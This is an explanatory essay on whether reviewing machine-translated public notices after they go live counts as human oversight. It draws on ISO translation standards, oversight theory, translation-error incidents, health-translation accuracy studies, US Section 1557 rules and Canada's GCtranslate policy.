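# Human review of AI output after it has gone live, and when it counts as oversight

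## What delayed review is and how it differs from approval before release

Delayed review is a human check of AI output after it has taken effect, such as when a page is already up or a message has already gone out. Some writers call it asynchronous review. Organisations use it when they produce more AI output than their staff can read in time, or when they want the output sooner than their staff can read it. Translation is a good field for studying it because translators have written standards for who checks a text, what they check it against, and when. Most use of machine translation, however, happens without a professional translator present. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues cite an estimate in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* that 99.97% of the people who use machine translation are not professional translators. They also cite a survey of 2,520 public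 service professionals in the UK, a third of whom had used it at work.

In a hypothetical case, a town finds bacteria in its water supply on Monday evening and writes a notice that begins "Do not drink the tap water until Friday." An AI system translates it into Spanish within seconds, but the town's only Spanish translator doesn't start work until nine on Tuesday morning.

The town can hold the Spanish notice until she approves it in the morning, or publish it at once and have her check it then. She reads the same text at the same hour either way. Holding the notice keeps Spanish speakers from reading a wrong version overnight, but it also leaves them without a correct one. If the town publishes at once, they can read whatever the AI system wrote from Monday evening until she checks it.

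Live output is AI output that people can already read, or that someone has already acted on, before any human has checked it. Delayed review is a human check of live output, such as checking a notice after publishing it. Review before release is a human check that someone must finish before the output takes effect, so the publisher holds the notice until the check is done, however long that takes.

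### Which kind of check would catch the error

Suppose the AI system wrote "No beba agua del grifo a partir del viernes." This is good Spanish for "Do not drink tap water from Friday onward." A reader would conclude that the water is safe tonight and dangerous from Friday, when the opposite is true.

The current translation vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Translation, interpreting and related technology* (2023), reserves "check" for the translator's own examination of the text on finishing it, though in everyday speech any reading of that sentence would be a check. According to the paraphrase by Barros (2017) in *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services*, translators go back over the whole text for omissions and errors of meaning, grammar and spelling, and correct them before delivery. A human translator who had misread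 "until" might catch the mistake this way, or might misread it again. With AI translation nobody performs this check, because a translator in ISO's vocabulary is a person, and a model rereading its own output therefore doesn't count.

Revision is the type of check best suited to this error. A reviser compares the entire translation with the source text for accuracy and faithfulness, and ISO's rules for translation services require the reviser to be someone other than the translator. A competent reviser who sees "until Friday" beside "a partir del viernes" ("from Friday on") can see the mismatch. Comparing only every tenth paragraph with the source doesn't count as revision, because the reviser must check the whole text.

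Monolingual review, which ISO calls "review", means reading the translation alone. In the 2023 vocabulary, its purpose is to check accuracy in the subject field. Here the sentence is likely to get through, because nothing in the Spanish itself is wrong. A water engineer might still stop at it, knowing that the bacteria are in the pipes now. Carpuat and colleagues report evidence that people who cannot read the source can interpret and repair machine output if they have background knowledge or alternative translations. So monolingual review can work, but it depends on the reviewer happening to know the fact that the translation got wrong.

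Proofreading comes last and would almost certainly miss it. The proofreader examines and corrects the final text before it goes to the client, and the definition of proofreading doesn't mention the source.

*Translation services* (ISO 18587, 2017) defines post-editing as editing and correcting machine output, and notes that the work involves three texts: the source, the machine's version and the final version. Full post-editing aims for something comparable to a human translation, so a full post-editor should catch the error. Light post-editing aims for a "merely comprehensible text", and the sentence about Friday is already comprehensible. The standard also lists accuracy among the general purposes of post-editing, and a careful light post-editor would fix the sentence, though a hurried one who changes only what is hard to read would leave it as it is.

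The town cannot count on its readers to report the mistake either. According to research surveyed by Carpuat and colleagues, errors of fluency lower people's trust in a machine translation more than errors of meaning do, even though errors of meaning can mislead more. Readers would therefore tend to complain about clumsy sentences, and the sentence with this mistake isn't clumsy.

### The standards put revision before delivery

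ISO 17100, *Translation services* (2015), sets out the work in a fixed order: translation, check, revision, review, proofreading, then "final verification and release". Client feedback comes after that. Monolingual review and proofreading are optional, but revision is required, and Barros describes it as a loop that can include retranslation and continues until the reviser and the translation service provider are satisfied. If a client's comments later show that the text needs changes, the provider corrects it and delivers it again. By then a second person has already examined the text, whereas delayed review plans the first human reading for after publication.

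Practice was looser than the standard even before AI translation became common. Barros found that at the United Nations language services in New York, a second person revised only junior translators' work.

Describing the review of a live AI translation as "revising" therefore stretches the term in two ways. The first concerns who wrote the text. Riondel (2026), in *The translator–reviser relationship in specialised translation*, defines revision as a second person's verification of a human translation, but AI output has no human translator. Balbo, in *Planned Revision of ISO 17100*, reports a continuing debate over whether post-editing is revision or only an initial translation that nobody has revised yet. On the second view, the town's translator counts as the first person to work on the notice on Tuesday, and it still lacks the check by a second person that the standard requires.

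ISO defines revision and monolingual review by what the person examines, and neither definition sets a deadline. Proofreading, however, is defined as happening before submission to the client or, in the 2015 wording, before printing. The deadline for revision comes from its place in the process that the standard describes. So when the translator revises a live notice, the work can meet the definition of revision but falls outside that process.

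Delivery is also a different event from publication. The town could publish the raw machine output on Monday evening and send it to an agency at the same time. The agency could post-edit, revise, verify and deliver it on Tuesday, with every step in the right order, but people would have been reading the wrong instruction all night. A certificate of conformity describes how the agency worked but doesn't show when the public started reading.

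ISO is rewriting both standards. The 2015 standard excludes raw machine translation plus post-editing, and ISO has registered a second edition as under development. The German standards body, DIN, put out the draft of the new post-editing standard, *Translation services* (2026), for comment until 11 November 2026. The draft uses the phrase "non-human translation output". Crossley's *ISO 18587* explains that this phrase is meant to cover generative AI as well as older machine translation systems. Neither Balbo's list of topics nor Crossley's list of changes includes checking text that is already public.

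### Gates, switches and the moment of effect

Writers on AI systems in general usually describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they disagree about what the phrases mean. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) keep the first two phrases but define them causally, by whether the process could produce its output without the person, instead of by the person's position.

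If the process cannot produce an output without the translator, she is in the loop, and Baum and Laux call her contribution a gate. If the process produces outputs by default, and she can prevent, change or override them or alter the process itself, she is on the loop and works as a switch. When she is off sick, a notice that needs her approval does not appear, but one that will appear at ten unless she objects still does. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation levels misses this difference in the kind of role the human has. It places a computer that acts only if a human approves one level below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto, as though the second merely had a little more authority.

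A mandatory signature is a gate before release even if the signer never reads the text. Approval can therefore come at the right time and still be worth very little. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people overseeing an AI system, says that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". Baum and Laux agree, and count someone as an overseer only if she is prepared to intervene and in a position to do so.

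Baum and Laux then divide the people on the loop by when they act. In the synchronous form, a person watches the system as it runs and can step in immediately. In the asynchronous form, the person reviews daily logs or weekly audits and steps in later; the three-month study describes its own setting as asynchronous. In the anticipatory form, the person sets limits before the system runs. For instance, the town might require approval before any AI translation containing a date goes out, and adjust that rule as results come in. The rule must be adjustable because Baum and Laux treat a choice that nobody can revisit as ordinary design.

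Baum and Laux distinguish synchronous from asynchronous review by whether a person can intervene before the particular output takes effect, not by how long the review takes. If an office collects a week's decisions, reviews the batch and only then releases them, they call the arrangement "synchronous with latency". Similarly, a leaflet that waits three weeks on a translator's desk before printing is still reviewed before release. Review after release is delayed review however soon it happens, even if the translator reads an emergency text message forty seconds after it went out.

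(There is a wrinkle in the batch example. If nothing in the batch can go out until the reviewer signs, then by the authors' own rule about signatures she is a gate, and not on the loop at all. For the people who receive the decisions it makes little difference, since in both cases the check can come first.)

A synchronous reviewer who changes an output becomes one of its causes, because it would not exist in that form without her. An asynchronous reviewer arrives after the decision, so on this account she cannot be among its causes. She can affect only later outputs, by adjusting settings or having the system retrained. Baum and Laux describe the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, as moving through a cycle of design, operation and inspection, with each inspection informing the next round of design. The town's translator on Tuesday is in the inspection phase. She can improve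 the next notice by adding "until" to a glossary that the AI system must follow, or by persuading the town to hold all water notices for approval.

All this fits a text message well, but a web page less well, because the notice stays up until Friday. If the translator changes "a partir del viernes" to "hasta el viernes" at half past nine on Tuesday, everyone who opens the page after that reads the right instruction. She has intervened before the notice had any effect on those readers, though too late for the people who read it on Monday evening.

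Baum and Laux do not discuss this, but they leave room for it by saying that the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. Their example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route, so the same driver is a gate for one process and a switch for the other. If the process is "publish the notice", Tuesday's correction comes after the fact. But if the process is "show the notice to a reader", it runs at every visit, so the correction is too late for earlier readers but in time for later ones. The second boundary seems better for any text that stays in use for a long time, since the value of a late correction depends on how many readers are still to come. Carpuat and colleagues, writing about the design of translation tools, likewise list shelf life separately from whether people use a translation in real time or later.

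### An output or a system

ISO distinguishes between two things the translator can do on Tuesday morning. Changing the wrong phrase on the page is a correction, which eliminates the error. Finding out why the AI system mistranslated "until" and removing the cause is a corrective action, which is meant to stop the error from recurring.

A similar division runs through the research on oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a group of twenty that includes Baum and Laux, separate real-time oversight from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight someone halts, modifies or overrides a single output before harm occurs, like a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight someone watches many outputs and then retrains or redesigns the system, or changes the task, the staff or the organisation around it, to prevent future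 harm. This second kind often works on aggregate data over days or weeks, and some faults show up nowhere else. Unfair treatment of a group, for example, may be invisible in any one decision. (They add a third layer, compliance oversight, for enforcing legal and contractual duties.)

A late correction to a web page falls between the two main kinds of oversight, real-time and systemic. It is too late to be real-time, because people have been reading the error since Monday. It isn't systemic if the translator just fixes the phrase and goes on to her next job, since the AI system may well make the same mistake in the next notice. A town that studied its errors carefully every month might greatly improve its translations, but this would not help a family that drank the water on Monday night.

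Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Delayed review could do either, but the evidence needed would differ. Someone who claims that the review protects readers of a given notice has to show how many of them read it after it was corrected. If the claim is that review keeps the AI system reliable, the evidence has to show that the kinds of errors it finds become rarer. When the translator checks on Tuesday morning a notice that went up on Monday, the evidence needed therefore depends on whether the aim is to oversee that notice or the system that will translate the next one.

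## Estimating the harm done before anyone reviews

The value of a late correction depends on what people have already done because of the error. Someone who read on Monday night that the town's water was safe until Friday, and then drank a glass, has already swallowed bacteria by the time the page is corrected on Wednesday. A neighbour who believed the page but drinks only bottled water can still benefit from the correction if they open the page again.

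### What a correction can still undo

Actions are the hardest to reverse. A patient who has taken the wrong dose can't undo it, and an applicant who missed a deadline may not get another. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) graded translations of discharge instructions from a Seattle children's hospital. In one example, the English plan for days when a child feels unwell tells the family to use rescue medication, but the translation left that out. A corrected sheet the next morning would help only the next time the child got worse.

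A false belief is easier to correct, at least in the person who read the page. The people that person told are harder to reach, because they may never have seen the page and have no reason to check it.

An organisation can correct a sentence faster than it can regain a reader's trust. A Spanish speaker who learns on Tuesday that Monday's notice had the dates backwards has good reason to doubt the next notice, even if it is right. She may learn of the error from the published correction, which gives the organisation a bad reason to make its corrections quietly.

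Some errors do little harm in any one hour but a lot over a month. During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the Virginia Department of Health's website carried a Google translation that said in Spanish that the vaccine was "not necessary", where the English said only that it was not required. According to an account published by the American Translators Association, students at George Mason University noticed the error and told Rebecca Vargas-Jackson, a member of the state's vaccination advisory workgroup. Graham's *Carroll Foy announces proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community* reports that the wording stayed up for nearly a month. A correction after one day would have prevented most of that harm, but only if the reviewer had recognized the error, and KFF Health News' *Spanish Translation On Virginia Website Says Vaccine ‘Not Necessary’* reports that the department at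 first defended the translation.

### Two errors and the people who noticed them

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian man who worked in construction in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook. His Arabic caption said "good morning", but Facebook's translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). The district police learned of the post and, knowing that attackers had used bulldozers before, arrested him on suspicion of incitement. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) dates the arrest to the same day as the post. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption before the arrest. The police discovered the mistake while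 questioning him and released him after a few hours.

They confirmed the story to reporters a week after the post. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* quotes a Facebook engineering manager, who apologised to the man and his family and said the company had "taken steps to address this particular issue".

The police found the error by interrogating the man it had harmed. A translator checking the caption for Facebook the next morning would have been too late to help him. The case also shows how badly reviewers can be misled when they read only the translation. A water engineer might know enough to spot the mistake in the water notice, but the officers' background knowledge made the wrong caption more believable. A commenter under Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) noticed that the translation came with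 a link inviting readers to rate it, but an officer who couldn't read Arabic had no way of judging its accuracy.

The second error lasted longer and did a different kind of harm. On Tuesday 15 July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted in Kannada that he had paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, translated the post automatically. The English version began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B."

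On Wednesday Siddaramaiah's media adviser emailed Meta to complain, according to PTI's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025). The state government asked the company to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it became more accurate. On Thursday Siddaramaiah complained in public, warning that such errors could harm "public understanding and trust", and Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem. On Friday the English version of the Instagram post still looked wrong to CNN's reporter, Orie (*Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death*). It no longer described the chief minister as dead, but it now described the actress "who passed away yesterday, paid his last respects", so that she seemed to be the one paying respects.

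The office of Siddaramaiah, the man whom the translation had declared dead, caught the error. Few other people could have, because readers of Kannada didn't need the English and most readers of the English couldn't check it against the Kannada. NDTV's *Meta Apologises After Facebook's Auto-Translation Declared Siddaramaiah Dead* reports his statement that Facebook often shows the translated version by default and that authors can't switch this off. His office's email added that many readers may not know they are looking at a translation.

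Both errors became news because they hurt or offended someone who could find out why. When a clinic's address is mistranslated, a family goes to the wrong building, finds it shut and goes home without learning that the translation was wrong. Published incidents are therefore a poor guide to how many errors there are, and an organisation can conclude very little from a lack of complaints.

In some systems almost nobody could complain. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe an emergency call centre in Ohio that accepts text messages to 911 in 55 languages and translates them by machine. The dispatcher sees the original beside the translation but usually can't read it. The sender sees neither the translation nor the language the software has assigned to the message, and isn't told that software is translating. No human translator checks the messages as they arrive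 or afterwards.

Two of the visitors tried the service in their own languages, and both had problems. The system was built for Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It also recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. If a mistranslation sent an ambulance to the wrong place, the dispatcher might never learn the cause. Delayed review would at least uncover such errors, but only in time to help later callers.

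### How many readings come before the correction

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much a late correction can still prevent. Suppose people read a text most when it is new and that readership halves every h hours. After h hours, half of all the readings it will ever get are over. After another h hours three quarters are over, then seven eighths, and so on. If the correction comes d hours after publication, the share of readings still to come is 2^(−d/h). The rest have already happened:

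exposure before correction = 1 − 2^(−d/h)

If the town published its water notice at half past nine on Monday evening and readership halved every six hours, it would have halved twice by the time the translator made the correction twelve hours later, and three quarters of the readings would already have happened.

Reviewers also miss things. The detection rate, p, is the share of serious errors placed before them that they find. Averaged over many pages with a serious error, the share of readings that review can protect is at most

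p × 2^(−d/h)

It is "at most" because finding an error doesn't mean readers see the right text. The delay d runs until the page is correct, which in the Kannada case was some time after Meta announced its fix.

Suppose a public health department publishes 10,000 AI-translated pages a month, and 0.5% of them, or 50 pages, contain a serious error. Reviewers read every page 24 hours after it goes live. They find 70% of the serious errors and immediately correct any error they find.

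Some of the pages are emergency notices, whose readership halves every six hours. It halves four times in 24 hours, so 93.75% of the readings happen before the review. With 70% detection, review can prevent at most 4.4% of the readings of notices with serious errors. If such a notice gets 1,000 readings, about 938 happen before the review, and review prevents about 44 of the other 62 on average.

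Other pages explain vaccination, and their readership halves every 30 days. Only 2.3% of the readings happen in the first day, so the same reviewers, working at the same speed, can prevent up to 68%.

| | Emergency notice (h = 6 hours) | Vaccination page (h = 30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure before a correction at 24 hours | 93.75% | 2.3% |
| Most that review can prevent, at 24 hours with 70% detection | 4.4% | 68% |
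| The same, if reviewers find every error | 6.25% | 98% |
| The same, with 70% detection but at 1 hour | 62% | 70% |

For the emergency notice, even perfect reviewers would prevent almost none of the bad readings if they reviewed it after 24 hours, while ordinary reviewers working within the hour could prevent most of them. But for the vaccination page, faster review gains less than two percentage points, and the main loss comes from the errors that reviewers don't find. They miss 15 of the 50 bad pages each month. If all 15 were long-lived pages and nobody looked at them again, the department would have 180 seriously wrong pages on its website after a year.

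The model's biggest weakness is that it counts readings, when a single early reading may do all the harm. For the bulldozer caption to do harm, only one police force had to believe it. Suppose that each reading of a wrong vaccination page has a 1% chance of leading to something irreversible, such as a parent giving a child a medicine that the doctor had ruled out. If the page gets 1,000 readings in total, about 23 of them come before the 24-hour review. The chance that at least one of those does irreversible harm is 1 − 0.99^23, or about 21%. At the same 1% rate, irreversible harm is practically certain for an emergency notice with 938 early readings. A text to 911 is a more extreme case because it has, in effect, one reader, who acts within minutes.

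Readership doesn't fall smoothly either. Much of the town is asleep on Monday night and reads the notice at breakfast, so a correction at six in the morning would prevent more harm than the formula implies. A vaccination page may have few readers until an outbreak. An organisation with page-view records can count the readings before and after a typical correction instead of using the halving assumption.

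The formula can also overestimate harm. It treats the harm from every reading before the correction as permanent, although a reader who believed the error but did not act on it may return and see the corrected version. But it also leaves out screenshots and forwarded messages, which still contain the error after the page is corrected.

### How often machine translations contain a serious error

The 0.5% is a made-up figure, and measured rates are mostly higher. Martos and colleagues took 34 sets of real discharge instructions from the Seattle hospital and had them translated into four languages, once by professionals and once by Azure AI Translator, a Microsoft system built specifically for translation. They divided each set into sections of about 30 to 80 words, 148 in all. Professional translators graded the sections without being told which version was which, and paediatricians settled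 the cases where the graders were unsure of the medical consequences. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

| Language | Sections with such an error: AI | Sections: professional | Whole sets with such an error: AI | Whole sets: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
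| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The professionals' errors matter when estimating harm, because the department can't assume that a human translation would have had none. In Spanish, the difference between the AI and the professionals was not statistically significant. The error rate also depends on the unit counted. Families take home the whole set of instructions, and nearly a quarter of the Spanish AI sets had at least one clinically impactful error, even though the rate per section was only 7%. When a supplier quotes an error rate, the department needs to ask whether it is per sentence, per section or per page.

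The hospital had chosen the specialised translation system partly because its informatics leaders feared that a large language model would make things up. Results for language models have been better, at least in Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 100 randomly sampled instructions from a Boston hospital. Two Spanish-speaking doctors and two medical interpreters reviewed the translations. One reviewer objected to the Spanish term for "concussion" in one translation, but the team judged the translation acceptable after a second look.

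That leaves no unacceptable translations in 100, which is a good result but can't establish that the error rate is as low as 0.5%. A system that made a serious error in one of every 200 documents would still translate 100 documents without a serious error about 61% of the time.

Smaller tests support the same ranking but don't establish the rate. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the September 2024 versions of three tools on four sets of instructions, translated into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional medical translators found no harmful errors from ChatGPT-4, and the study reports five potentially harmful ones from Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. But each tool produced only twelve translations. A 2026 review, *Beyond translation*, describes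 a larger gap between languages in work by Kong and colleagues (2025). Over 90% of sentences in Spanish and Chinese had no error that could affect understanding or instructions. In Russian the figure was about 89% for GPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and up to 6% of instruction sets had potentially harmful errors.

Speech is harder to translate than written text. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) took 14 passages of doctors' real speech, hesitations included, and read them aloud to Google Translate's voice mode in early 2026. Interpreters translated the same passages into the same six languages. Professional translators then translated all the results back into English, and a clinician judged the discrepancies without knowing which came from the app. A third of the app's passages had a clinically significant error,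 compared with 4.8% of the interpreters'. The app's rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese and 42.9% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. A department should expect lower error rates for written pages, but perhaps not for automatically dubbed videos.

The newest models in these studies did well on a different kind of test. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four 2025 models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2) translate 22 medical documents into eight languages and then back into English. Software scored how close the result was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Every model averaged above 0.92. Tagalog and Haitian Creole, for which models have little training text, together scored 0.952, against 0.948 for the four languages with the most training text. The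 difference was not statistically significant, though the team warns that this doesn't prove the two groups are equal.

These scores suggest that the gap between languages has narrowed since the older systems, but they don't count serious errors. A long page about water safety with "from Friday" in place of "until Friday" would probably still score high, because nearly all of its meaning would be intact. Vaccine information sheets also scored lower than cancer leaflets (0.919 against 0.984), which would matter to the health department.

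For legal text, the evidence here consists of examples, with no error rate to put into an estimate. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI, Machine Translation, and Access to Justice* reports a February 2025 talk by Cristina Llop, who had reviewed live machine-translated exchanges between legal-help staff and the people who contacted them. The software often turned "trial" into "test" and "warrant" into "court order". It also translated "due date" as the date a baby is due. In many exchanges, both sides wrongly thought they had understood each other. Someone who expects a test might well miss her trial, and correcting the message afterwards wouldn't get her the hearing back. Llop's examples do show what a reviewer should look for.

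A different error rate would change the number of bad pages but not the percentages in the exposure table, which are shares of the readings of bad pages. At the 24% that Martos and colleagues found for whole sets in Spanish, the department would publish about 2,400 bad pages a month instead of 50, and reviewers with 70% detection would miss about 720. That rate is probably too pessimistic for a current language model, and the hospital's definition included errors that only delayed care. The department would still have to demonstrate the 0.5% rate on its own pages.

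It would have to make this estimate for each language separately. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 pages are in languages that the system handles well, and 10 of those have serious errors. The other 500 are in Somali, and 40 of those have serious errors. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but a page opened at random has an 8% chance of being seriously wrong for a Somali reader and about a 0.1% chance for everyone else.

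## Deciding what may go live first, how much to check and how soon

A health department that knows roughly how often its translations go wrong in each language still has to decide which pages may go up before a translator has read them. In American health care, part of that decision is set by law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has issued a rule under it to protect people with limited English. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) explains that the rule binds virtually every organisation in the health system, including public health departments, insurers and nursing homes.

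### Three triggers and no deadline

The rule deals with machine translation in one sentence, paragraph (c)(3) of section 92.201. The current wording is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. A qualified human translator, meaning someone with demonstrated skill in both written languages, must review a machine translation if any one of these is true:

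- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language"

These triggers can apply to simple text as well as difficult medical prose, so the department can't sort its pages by how difficult they look. The sentence "The clinic has moved to 14 Mill Street" is simple, but it is arguably critical to access because a patient who goes to the wrong street doesn't get treated. A page on vaccine side effects probably meets all three triggers, while a news item about the hospital's charity run probably meets none.

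The sentence sets no time for the review, so read on its own, it would allow a translator to first open the page a month after publication. Paragraph (b) makes that reading harder to defend, because it requires language help to be "accurate and timely", and a page with the dates backwards isn't accurate while it is up, even if someone reviews it later. But "timely" also counts against holding a page for too long, since even a perfect translation of the water notice doesn't help if it only appears on Saturday.

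Paragraph (e) allows a bystander to interpret temporarily in an emergency that threatens someone's safety if no qualified interpreter is immediately available. The qualified interpreter who arrives later must confirm or supplement what the bystander said. HHS thus wrote an explicit exception for people whose work is checked afterwards, but not for software, so a strict reader could conclude that software doesn't get one.

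### Acting first in an emergency

The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, took a more lenient view in a 2024 letter to health organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*. It accepted that in "exigent circumstances" a translator may be unable to look at a machine translation until the emergency is over. The letter's example is an emergency medical technician who has to treat someone urgently when no other language help is available. Using machine translation may then be reasonable while someone finds a qualified interpreter, but a qualified human translator must check the translation afterwards, "as soon as practicable".

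The office treats this as an exception, so it evidently expects review to come first the rest of the time. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a law firm's note to clients, omits this distinction and applies "as soon as practicable" to critical documents in general. A hospital that relied on the note might publish machine-translated consent forms all year and have a translator read them when she had time, which the letter does not support.

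The exception has three conditions. The need must be urgent, there must be no other language help, and the later check is compulsory. Suppose the town's water notice comes from a health department that receives federal money. The notice is plainly urgent on Monday night. Whether the town had no alternative is less clear, since it might have phoned an agency with night staff, or kept a stock of notices that a translator had prepared in advance with a gap for the date. And "as soon as practicable" may mean ringing the translator at home at ten that evening instead of waiting until she arrives at nine. (The letter's example is a conversation with one patient, so applying it to a notice with thousands of readers is already a stretch.)

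A department that publishes everything before review because it never has enough translators would struggle to meet the first condition, since a shortage that recurs every month is the result of its own staffing decisions.

For text outside the triggers, the office doesn't ask for a review but says patients "should be warned" that the translation may contain errors. A warning takes almost no effort to add and lets a cautious patient phone to confirm. But it doesn't show which sentence is wrong, and patients who need the translation can't check it against the English.

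### What waiting costs

The conditions in the letter make more sense once the cost of holding a page is on the table too. People who arrive before the translator has done her work will find either a machine translation or nothing. Let e be the chance that the machine translation has a serious error. Let B be the good that a correct translation does one reader and H the harm that a wrong one does, both compared with finding nothing. If n people arrive before the check, publishing first gains, on average,

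n × [(1 − e) × B − e × H]

which is positive when

H / B < (1 − e) / e

The number of early readers, n, cancels out, so a longer delay increases both the possible good and the possible harm but doesn't change which choice is better. With an error rate of 0.5%, publishing before review is better unless a wrong page does more than 199 times as much harm as a right page does good. The limit falls to 11.5 times at an error rate of 8%, as with the Somali pages in the earlier example, and to about three times at 24%.

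Comparing an unchecked translation with no translation changes some intuitions about what to publish first. A Spanish speaker who finds no notice on Monday night will probably drink the water anyway. The notice with the dates backwards leaves her little worse off, unless she would otherwise have asked a neighbour, while a correct one protects her. So H is small, B is large, and the town should publish. But a family leaving hospital without translated instructions would ask for an interpreter, who is probably on call. A machine translation saves them a short wait, and a wrong dose in it could injure the child, so the hospital should hold the sheet until someone has checked it. In the letter's terms, the ward has an alternative to machine translation, unlike the ambulance crew.

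The exposure figures support the same conclusion. Holding an emergency notice for a day would keep it from nearly all its readers, while delaying a vaccination page by a day would lose very little. The case for publishing before review is therefore strongest where a next-day review can repair the least, and an organisation that publishes long-lived pages unchecked takes a risk for a small gain in speed.

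### Whether the rule and the letter still stand

HHS issued both documents in 2024, under the previous administration, but the sentence on machine translation was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) notice of 2 June lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.201, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. HHS said on 1 June that it would keep enforcing the protections against discrimination by national origin, which cover language. *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States*, by the health policy organisation KFF, notes that the executive order of March 2025 that made English the official language didn't override Section 1557 either.

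The letter's position is weaker. According to its own footnote, it doesn't bind the public and only advises how the department may apply the law. The letter isn't on the office's January 2026 list of documents it was withdrawing or disowning, *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192*, but that falls short of a fresh endorsement. A hospital can treat the emergency exception as the office's last stated reading of the rule, but shouldn't base its whole publishing schedule on it.

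Enforcement may also have softened. On 23 July 2026 HHS announced that it would now enforce Title VI, the older civil rights law on race and national origin, only against intentional discrimination. The announcement doesn't mention Section 1557, and the duty to have a translator review a page applies whatever the hospital intended. Nine days earlier the Department of Homeland Security had withdrawn its own guidance on limited English for the bodies it funds, in a notice reproduced by the immigration lawyers' association AILA as *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026). A department that ignored the rule in late 2026 would still be breaking it, but federal enforcement might be less likely.

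### Sorting texts by reader or by consequence

Canada's federal government sorts its texts mainly by who will read them. Its Translation Bureau, which translates for federal departments, developed GCtranslate, an AI tool for public servants. Six departments took part in the pilot, and officials meant the tool for lower-risk and repetitive texts, according to Slator's *Government of Canada Launches GCtranslate*. The tool became available to the whole public service in June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026).

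The binding direction is in the Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*. Departments should use the tool by default for routine internal translation. They must have a professional translator, either at the Translation Bureau or at the department's own equivalent, review "high-impact" translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. For GCtranslate output in general, the notice "strongly" recommends review. The Bureau's advice in *Using new language technologies and machine translation* is broader, recommending professional revision whenever the output "will be distributed". That would include a circular to staff, and it means the revision comes before the distribution.

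Deciding by who will read the text is convenient because the sender always knows the reader, but it can miss serious cases. An instruction to laboratory staff about a gas leak is internal, yet a mistake in it could kill someone. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate presentation*, the responsible department's guidance for users, instead says they should consider going to the Translation Bureau if an error could endanger health or safety, lead to complaints or legal proceedings, damage the government's reputation, or violate the Official Languages Act. This test would catch the gas leak instruction, but it relies on the judgment of the public servant who wants the text in a hurry and who may not read the other language well enough to imagine how the translation could go wrong.

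ISO's 2026 draft standard on post-editing also calls for sorting jobs before translating them. According to the published table of contents, preparation starts with suitability (clause 7.2.1), followed by project planning. Annex C has about five pages on suitability analysis, including a table of questions on whether non-human translation and post-editing suit the job. The annex is "informative", which in ISO's usage means guidance and not a requirement. The table of contents doesn't include the questions themselves, so it is unclear whether ISO asks how soon people will act on the text or whether anyone may publish it before the post-editor has finished. Until the standard is out, a department could reasonably use the Canadian questions and add one about what the reader will do if there is no translation.

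MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported in November that GCtranslate had made a large number of errors in its first six months. To decide how much to check, a department would need to know how many texts those errors came from and whether the errors were in emails between colleagues or on public pages.

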